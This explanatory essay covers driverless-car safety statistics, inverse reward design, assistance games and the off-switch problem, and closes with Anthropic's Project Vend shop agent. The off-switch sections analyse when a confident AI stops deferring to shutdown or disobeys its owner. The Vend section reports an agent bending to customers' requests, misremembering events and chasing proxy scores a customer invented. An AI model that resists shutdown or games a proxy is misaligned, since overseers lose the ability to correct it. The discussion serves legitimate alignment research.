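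A simulator can generate endless varied scenes and still omit the ones a particular policy needs. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPHINX* that learned drivers often fail even when the relevant object is visible, because they attend to the wrong part of the image or give a fixed road marking more weight than a moving car. Two crashes that look the same in the results can have different causes. Their system therefore examines what the policy was attending to and how uncertain it was, then generates new scenes that target the weakness it finds.

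This helps with weaknesses that already appear in some simulated scene, but a person or a model still has to come up with rare events such as the elephant. A vast range of video includes many events that no driving engineer would list, possibly including traffic breaks, so a world model trained on it is a better source of surprises than a team of engineers. But it can also simulate those events incorrectly. For example, if simulated drivers always yield to a car that edges into their lane, the policy will learn to rely on that.

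### Waymo's crash record

Learned driving now has a large safety record. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes for the period up to June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
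| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The comparison includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, weighted toward the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury figure upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, presents an earlier version of the analysis covering 56.7 million miles.

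The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports up to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% below that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure.

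The results vary widely by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure depends on two crashes.

San Francisco also shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to dense districts. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but would be 47% below the IIHS one. Dense streets have more crashes, so Waymo's adjustment is reasonable in principle, but how large the benefit is in San Francisco is much less certain than whether there is one.

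Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect of this using crashes of several companies' driverless cars. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer with regard to the overall reduction.

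Another criticism is that human drivers are a low standard. The human rates include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating them does not by itself make a driverless service "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Still, the average human driver is a fairly relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to take a taxi tonight.

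Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS President David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### Fewer crashes, different failures

A fleet with this record has also driven past school buses and into closed freeway lanes, which people seldom do when signs and cones are in plain view. These incidents don't count toward the crash rate because none of them involved a crash, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways anyway.

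People and software also tend to fail for different reasons. People mostly know what to do but fail to do it because they are distracted, drunk or in a hurry. These lapses can happen on any road, and one driver's lapse doesn't make a driver across town more likely to have one. Software can have a gap in what it has learned, and every car running the same release has the same gap.

The crash reports are consistent with this. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark and single-vehicle crashes are 97% below, but rear-end crashes are only 48% below. Most of the remaining rear-end crashes were probably not caused by the driverless car. Jang found that in the more serious ones, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often. In crashes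 between vehicles crossing an intersection straight ahead, the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human drivers. Some of those cars may have been yielding properly, but the figure would also be expected if cars sometimes stop in the wrong place when their software is uncertain.

An average can hide the difference. Suppose the fleet has a quarter of the human crash rate on ordinary miles and ten times the human rate on unusual ones.

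| | Crashes per million ordinary miles | Crashes per million unusual miles | Overall rate if 1 mile in 1,000 is unusual | Overall rate if 1 mile in 100 is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 40 | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Driverless fleet | 1 | 400 | 1.40 | 4.99 |

When unusual miles are rare, the fleet has 65% fewer crashes than human drivers. If it moves somewhere with ten times as many unusual miles, it has more crashes than they do, even though neither the software nor the human drivers have changed. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

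### How many miles are enough

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet gathers data on them slowly. If deaths occur at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance is 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require roughly 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

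Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first threshold, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage still too low for statistically significant results.

The human rate to compare against is also uncertain. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, twice the national figure, partly because the count includes every vehicle in a crash. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. At the human rate, about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and there would be none about a third of the time.

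These calculations all assume that the same driver covers all the miles, but Waymo's software changes regularly. The company pools its releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part to compare. At the fleet's pace in early 2026, a release used for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be about 16 times the human rate.

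Miles driven on earlier releases still provide some evidence, since most of the software carries over. If each monthly release makes all earlier miles count for 10% less, the evidence levels off at the equivalent of about 170 million miles, however long the fleet drives. But an average discount can hide a serious change, such as the release that made some of Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

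### Kinds of event nobody has seen

Those limits apply when the outcome is known but its rate is not. A company also wants to know how often its cars will meet a new kind of event. The Good-Turing rule, used earlier on the closed-lane incidents, estimates this from the share of past events that were the only one of their kind.

This is because, if all the events, including the next one, were shuffled into a random order, each would be equally likely to come last. The last event is of a new kind only if no other event matches it, so the chance of a new kind is the share of all these events that have no match. The share of recorded events that have no match is a good estimate of that chance.

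Suppose Waymo logged 1,000 unusual events and 60 of them had no match. About 6% of future unusual events would then be new to the fleet. If the cars met 500 unusual events a week, the policy would have to handle about 30 of them without a precedent. This estimate is valuable in an open environment because it doesn't require a list of what the new events might be.

The estimate depends on how analysts sort events into kinds. Almost every event is new if each arrangement of cones counts as its own kind, and almost none are if a single category called "road closed" covers them all. A sensible rule is to group two events when training on one would teach the policy to handle the other. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe events are, and it assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so it would be far too low after a move to a snowy city.

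### What low regret requires

A policy that handles new situations well must have learned something more general than a list of situations. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). A *causal model* is a diagram of which variables affect which others, with the probabilities of each effect. They showed that if an agent keeps its regret low under a wide enough set of changes to its environment, anyone who knows its choices under those changes can use those choices to work out an approximate causal model. The agent must therefore have learned such a model in some form. As the agent's regret falls, the error in the recovered model shrinks proportionally.

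The junction car illustrates the method. With a clear view, the penalty is 1 for going and 20 for waiting. Suppose we don't know what the car has learned about lorries that block the view. We put a lorry there in a fraction q of trials, chosen at random, and give the car the value of q but don't let it detect the lorry. If the car switches from going to waiting when q reaches 39%, it must be treating the penalty for going when a lorry blocks the view as about 50, which means a collision risk of 1 in 2,000. If the car may have a regret of up to 1, it could switch anywhere between about 37% and 41%, so we could only place the risk between roughly 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 1,900.

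The changes have to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. In ordinary driving data, umbrellas and long braking distances occur together, so a car that brakes early when it detects umbrellas does well. If a water main bursts on a sunny day, the road is wet but nobody has an umbrella, so this car brakes too late. To have low regret in both cases, a car must have learned that water, not umbrellas, lengthens braking distances.

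"Wide enough" is a strict condition. The proof uses changes to every variable that affects the cost, including variables the agent can't observe, and random mixtures of those changes. It also assumes that the agent knows which change has taken place. Fleet data contain only the changes that happen to occur on the road. A simulator can vary water and umbrellas independently, but the policy then learns the simulator's causal model, including any mistakes.

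Two further conditions limit how far the theorem applies to driving. It assumes a fixed list of variables, so it doesn't cover situations that add a new one. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine how good the outcome is. That is reasonable for judging whether a road is wet, but not for merging into traffic, where other drivers react to the car.

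The theorem is still useful to both sides of the argument about learning. It gives some support to the hope that a policy that succeeds in very varied conditions has understood something about them. It also means that a good record in ordinary conditions doesn't prove such understanding, because a policy can achieve that record by relying on cues, such as umbrellas, that are only correlated with what matters.

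### A world too big to learn once

Javed and Sutton argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent, which can neither perceive all of it nor store the best action for every state. Faster computers don't remove the difficulty, since the world contains other agents and computers that grow more complex too. The agent must therefore rely on approximations, and it often does better if it keeps adjusting them to its current surroundings than if it settles on a fixed set.

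Suppose a car can store only one number, the share of drivers who let it merge. That share is 80% in one town and 20% in another, and the car alternates between them each month. If it learns the long-run average, 50%, it is wrong by 30 percentage points every day. If it uses its last 50 attempts to merge, its estimate is typically within about 6 points after a few days in a town. A car with more memory could store a number for each town, but it would still need to keep learning because there are always more towns and drivers' habits change.

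Training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A network can also lose its ability to learn new things. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) with a network that learned to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units.

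Recent results on forgetting are more hopeful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained on a new task by reinforcement learning, from their own attempts, forgot less than models trained to copy examples, even when both were equally good at the new task. Models forgot more the further training moved their behaviour from where it began. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a follow-up by Shenfeld and colleagues, uses two copies of the same model. One is given a demonstration, and the other is trained to match its output without seeing the demonstration. One model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. But this is a much easier test than years of changing traffic, where forgetting a single response can kill someone.

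Continual learning also makes the statistical problem worse. If a car's software adjusted itself every night, each new version would have no driving record of its own and would need a new Aligned-PAC test. Driverless taxi companies compromise by collecting data continuously and releasing new software at intervals, which gives them time to test each version but leaves the cars out of date between releases. When something in a city changes overnight, sending the fleet a message, like the blackout mark that Waymo added, is faster than retraining and changes much less of what the company has tested.

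### Guarantees and track records

Sifakis calls the idea that scale alone will produce dependable systems a "technically unfounded gamble". He notes that systems whose failure can kill people must fail no more than around once in 100 million hours, which AI components alone can't currently guarantee. Engineers can design traditional systems for such rates and verify the design, but a learned system's behaviour emerges from millions of parameters that nobody wrote. He adds that even a good model of the world only predicts what will happen, and doesn't determine what the agent should do when its goals conflict.

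Testing can't currently close the gap. To show a rate of one failure in 100 million hours with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to drive 300 million hours without a failure. At 25 miles an hour, that is 7.5 billion miles, nearly 28 times Waymo's total, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

But his standard is much stricter than the one human drivers meet. At the same speed, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 27 deaths per 100 million hours. A fleet could save many lives without coming close to one failure in 100 million hours, and a regulator who insisted on that rate would keep the more dangerous human drivers on the road in the meantime. The standard makes more sense for failures that every car shares, because a fault in one software release can affect thousands of cars on the same day.

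Waymo also doesn't depend on scale alone. Its validation layer is the kind of separate component that Sifakis wants, and it may be possible to verify the part that checks physical limits such as braking distance. In August 2026 Waymo described the layer as an established part of its system, but its cars drove into closed freeway lanes eleven more times that autumn. A check against traffic law, like a limit on the operating domain, works only if the system recognises that the lane is closed.

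## An agent that doubts its stated goal: the lava experiment

A check against traffic law covers only the situations the law's writers thought of, and the same may be true of the objective itself. Designers usually test an objective in the situations they have in mind, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that this makes it reliable only in those situations. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a similar assumption. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of *Inverse Reward Design*, has also argued that treating objectives as fixed and known leads to systematic misalignment, according to Duffey (2026) in *Admissibility Alignment*.

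The proposed remedy is for the machine to treat the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. People interpret ordinary speech the same way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

### Reading a reward as evidence

In the group's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and the target. She wouldn't want the robot to drive into lava, but she never mentions this because lava never comes up.

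Alice's objective is a reward, so higher is better. Each path ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and a list of weights w gives the reward for each feature. The total reward is w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice writes, M̃ the training map, and w\* the true weights. According to a follow-up study, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer knows the true weights only implicitly.

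The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it makes the robot behave well in training, as judged by the true weights:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the list of features averaged over the paths the robot takes in training when it follows w̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is zero, she writes them at random and the robot can't learn anything from them.

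Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate w is the true reward:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of the candidate before the robot receives Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that gives a high reward to every path would seem likely whichever reward Alice wrote.

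No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. Candidates that differ only in their lava weight therefore fit Alice's reward equally well.

With invented numbers, suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one with four squares of dirt and one with two squares of grass. Each dirt square has a penalty of 1. Each grass square may have a penalty of 3 or 1, and each lava square may have a penalty of 100 or a gain of 100, like a pot of gold. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass. She writes the first, and β is 1.

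| Penalty for grass | Lava | Probability before | Chance that Alice would write this reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Penalty of 100 | 25% | 88% | 44% |
| 3 | Gain of 100 | 25% | 88% | 44% |
| 1 | Penalty of 100 | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| 1 | Gain of 100 | 25% | 12% | 6% |

The robot can now be fairly confident that Alice dislikes grass, but the odds on lava are still even.

### Planning around the doubt

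On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and one of lava, or go around the lava over eight squares of dirt. Alice's reward has no entry for lava. If the software sets the missing value to zero, a robot that takes her reward literally compares penalties of 2 and 8 and drives into the lava.

Averaging over the candidates doesn't help, because the possible gain of 100 cancels the possible penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use worst-case planning. They draw a sample of candidates w₁, w₂ and so on from the probabilities above, and choose the path ξ that maximises

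the minimum, over all wᵢ in the sample, of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The short route now has a worst-case penalty of 102 and the long one a penalty of 8, so the robot goes round.

The planner can use the worst candidate for the whole path or the worst candidate for each square. Choosing separately for each square is more cautious, but it was much more reliable in tests because the sample needs only one candidate that penalises lava. The whole-path version needs a single candidate that is right about every bad terrain.

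The planner also needs a common zero point for the candidates. Suppose one candidate gives paths A and B rewards of 5 and 3, and another gives them 1 and 4. B has the better worst case, 3 against 1. If we add 10 to both of the second candidate's rewards, B still scores higher under that candidate, but A now has the better worst case, 5 against 3. If the designer sets the zero at the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates conflict, much like the frozen robot in a crowd. Setting the zero at the average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

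### The lava results

The experiment took place in a simulated grid. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often a robot using their method entered a lava square with how often a robot that took the same reward literally did.

| Condition | What the robot can detect | How the literal robot goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
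| Side effect | Every terrain, including lava | The weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Conflicting sensors | Terrain, through two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no lava category | A formula fitted to the familiar terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
| Classifier | A label for each square: dirt, grass or target | The classifier may label lava as the target |

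The inference method entered lava much less often than the literal robot in the two simple conditions. For example, when the sensors disagreed, it went to a target that both sensors recognised. It did about as well with raw observations. This is the most impressive result because neither Alice's reward nor the robot's software had a category for lava.

The classifier condition was much harder for both. If a map has ten lava squares and the classifier has a 10% chance of mislabeling each one, there is a 65% chance of at least one false target. The robot's uncertainty about the reward doesn't help much when the classifier has already labeled the unfamiliar terrain as something familiar.

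The researchers, not real designers, picked the rewards or drew them at random, and real engineers may make more systematic mistakes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) reports user studies in which people wrote a separate reward for each environment, and one common reward was inferred from all of them. This makes the designer's job easier, but it can only show whether the agent should avoid lava if one of the environments contains some.

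### Learning the goal while helping

In inverse reward design, the robot interprets the objective once, before it acts. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. The machine chooses its actions based on what both have done so far, so it can learn what the person wants along the way. Its reward depends on the person's real goal, not their approval, which removes the incentive to deceive them.

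Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400, set in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't access. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

When trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to compare possible actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with a simulated partner based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

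| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested AssistanceZero with 16 real people, who each built the same house alone and with three assistants. The participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

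This is good evidence that a machine can work out a hidden goal from a huge number of possibilities. It is weaker evidence about the lava problem, because the goals were complete blueprints of houses similar to those in training. Each blueprint included everything in the game that could matter to the builder.

A 2026 successor, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues), applies the idea to assistants based on language models. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. Before acting, it simulates the answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the user's trouble. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask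 questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

Roughly half of that lead came from giving REVOIR examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions. Language models simulated all the users, so real people may be harder to predict.

Both systems rely on approximations. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of policies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. It gives the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for games the two play repeatedly.

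### Avoiding the pot of gold

A robot that avoids everything new also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. In the invented example, if the square holds a gain of 100, going round it has a regret of 106.

The more new things an environment contains, the fewer familiar paths it has, just as a denser crowd leaves fewer clear paths. In a city, where almost every street has something new, there may be no familiar path.

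One reply is to average over the candidates but start with a prior that treats unfamiliar things as slightly more likely to be harmful than helpful. In the lava example, the robot goes round as soon as the chance that lava is harmful exceeds 53%. It would then change its route if it had evidence that the square probably holds gold, whereas a worst-case planner would still go round if its sample included even one candidate in which the square is harmful. In the Minecraft game, an assistant that maximises its average score should place a block once that block is more than 50% likely to be right, but a worst-case planner would have to be certain first.

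Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the main remedy, and REVOIR shows that an assistant can ask few of them. An assistant can also start with work that suits almost any goal, such as digging a house's foundation. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar principle to a coding assistant, which writes routine code that helps the programmer do more and stops when the programmer has a real choice to make. It does this without asking questions or learning from feedback, and programmers in a user study preferred it to a baseline assistant. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of inferring goals, but it leaves the hardest decisions to a person, so it doesn't work when no one is there to make them, as in an empty driverless taxi.

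### When the true goal is not a candidate

The agent can only infer a reward that is among the candidates in its prior, and more evidence cannot add new ones. Suppose Alice's software describes each square by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, and every candidate reward is a weighted sum of the three. Every candidate that penalises lava may then also misjudge dirt.

Such a gap can also make a machine disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) gives the example of an owner who takes the wheel because her self-driving car is going too fast in the snow. If none of the car's candidate goals includes snow, the best explanation it has for her action may be that she made a mistake. The paper finds that a robot whose model leaves out relevant features obeys too little, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more, and it recommends erring towards a richer model. It also argues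 that a robot with a suitable model should nearly always obey a person's first order, so calculations that favour disobeying it are a sign that the model is probably missing something.

The warning sign detects a gap only when somebody gives an order. Lava on an empty map wouldn't trigger it.

A prior can include the true goal but give it too little weight. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) demonstrates this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small structure. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. For shape B, one block has to go at the side and one on top, in either order.

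Suppose the person wants A and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people simply do what the task requires, so this move has a probability of 1 if the goal is A and ½ if it is B. If the robot started with a probability b for A, it now has

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

That is below one half whenever b was below one third. So a robot that started more than two-thirds sure of B finishes B, whatever the person does with their block.

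Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to communicate. Putting the block on top rules out A, so someone who wanted B would have put it there. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants A. This worked in their block-building test whatever the robot's starting belief. The likely drawback is that someone who wants B but puts a block at the side without thinking will get A.

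### When a certain machine stops deferring

Russell's group also argues that doubt about the goal gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's decision. Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

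| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Value of waiting if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A robot that is 60% sure its action is good does much better by waiting, because the person will stop the action if it is bad. A robot that is 99% sure gains almost nothing by waiting, even if the person judges perfectly, and does worse by waiting if the person makes mistakes. Some disobedience of this kind is sensible. The group gives the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

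The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A machine that has learned all it can from people has no reason to keep deferring to them, even if it has reached the wrong conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so its doubt does not stop it from filling the universe with paperclips.

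Defenders of the approach reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correcting, and that no rational agent would defer forever to people it understands better than they understand themselves. They see false certainty as the danger and a broad prior as the defence against it. That is a fair answer in principle, but designers wanted an off switch partly because they might get the prior wrong, and this off switch fails if the prior is wrong.

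### A missing fact or a missing goal?

A machine can also defer for reasons unrelated to doubt about its goal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is compatible with. Both know the value of every outcome.

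| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, the user does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. It waits with the newer code because the user has a fact it lacks. The formula in the off-switch game also doesn't distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wishes, because it contains only the total value of the action. An assistant's deference therefore doesn't show which of the two it is uncertain about.

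The robot's failure in the lava experiment can be explained by a flaw in its objective, as Russell's side argues, because Alice left lava out. It could also be explained by the robot's lack of knowledge about the world. Alice did ask it to reach the target, and a robot that could predict that lava would destroy it would go around the lava even if its reward didn't mention lava.

That reply does not work for a flower bed. The robot can cross the flowers unharmed and arrive early, and learning more about soil or wheels would not make that a bad result under Alice's reward. Either the objective has to change, or the robot has to learn what Alice wants.

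The practical test so far has been to give the machine the missing fact and see whether its action improves. This test is informative only if the added fact concerns something other than people's wishes and the scoring rule stays the same. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* treats learning people's true preferences as merely learning more about the world, since a perfect description of the universe would include them. On that definition, every incomplete objective is a missing fact, so the test can't tell the two apart.

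The lava experiment includes faults in both the objective and the labeling. In the side-effect condition, a robot that takes its objective literally detects the lava correctly and drives in anyway, so the fault is in the objective. In the classifier condition, the software may label lava as the target. Correcting the label removes the false reward, but there is still no penalty for entering lava.

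When a robot is unsure about both the state of the world and what people want, engineers can measure which doubt matters more. Duffey's system, for instance, varies the state of the world and people's values separately in simulation. Suppose the robot's software gives a 90% chance that some plants are flowers rather than weeds, and a 50% chance that Alice minds about flowers. Crushing flowers she minds about has a penalty of 60, and going round has a penalty of 10. Without more information, the robot goes round. Identifying the plants first would lower the average penalty from 10 to 9, while asking Alice what she wants would lower it to 5, so doubt about the goal matters more here than doubt about the plants.

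Whether a stated goal can be complete depends partly on how people state it. "Win this chess game" is complete because the rules settle everything that counts. "Carry the passenger there safely" may also be complete, since "safely" covers lava and anything else that could hurt the passenger, but a machine can't calculate with the word until somebody defines it. Russell's claim is most convincing for the exact formulas that such definitions produce. Defenders of a fixed goal usually mean the goal as stated in ordinary language, so the two sides are often talking about different things.

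Behaviour alone may not reveal which fault a machine has. The junction car calculated a penalty of 50 for going with a blocked view by multiplying a collision penalty of 100,000 by a chance of 1 in 2,000. A car with a collision penalty of 50,000 and a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would also get 50 and wait. To tell the cars apart, engineers could replace both forecasts with the true chance, say 1 in 4,000. The penalties for going would then be 25 and 12.5, against 20 for waiting, so the first car would wait and the second would go. But this test requires a forecast that engineers can replace, and an end-to-end network doesn't have a separate forecast.

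## An AI agent runs a shop: one number to maximise, many ways to go wrong

A machine can calculate with a shop's balance without first needing a definition, as it would for "safely". In spring 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, let one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The team nicknamed it Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop didn't make money.

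The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied people to restock it for an hourly fee. The company also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent. The agent, Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It could search the web, email suppliers and chat with customers on Slack, an office messaging system. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Claudius also had tools for keeping notes on its finances.

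### What the agent needed to know

| Decision | Environmental parameter |
|---|---|
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online | Whether the customer was joking |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes that were below what it paid | The supplier's current price |
| Charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff got it free | What customers could get elsewhere |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Its own account details |
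| Ended its discounts, then brought them back within days | What it had already decided |

A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of drinks, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Buying the drinks would make money on average if there was more than a 15% chance that the customer was serious, and asking for payment first would remove the risk that the offer was a joke, which it could easily have been in an office where people ordered tungsten cubes for fun. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from the metal cubes, which Claudius bought in quantity and sold at a loss.

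Some of these failures persisted after the agent learned the missing fact. A customer pointed out the free Coke Zero, and Claudius kept its price. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but soon offered them again. A 25% discount for nearly everyone wipes out the profit on any item marked up by a third or less.

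Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the discounts came more from a wrongly learned goal than from uncertainty about the right action. The instruction to make a profit stayed the same all month, but the agent was partly trying to please whoever was talking to it.

Poor memory is a competing explanation, because an agent can't stick to a decision it has forgotten. Anthropic calls learning and memory substantial challenges in this phase. On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

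### Customers who rewrite the score

Andon Labs later installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines took more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

A customer in one office asked the agent to include scores for trust and business in every message. The agent then started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and rated the exchange 10 out of 10 on both scores. Andon Labs observed that the agent seemed far more focused on those scores than on profit. The customer's request had in effect given the agent a new proxy that was easier to raise than the balance.

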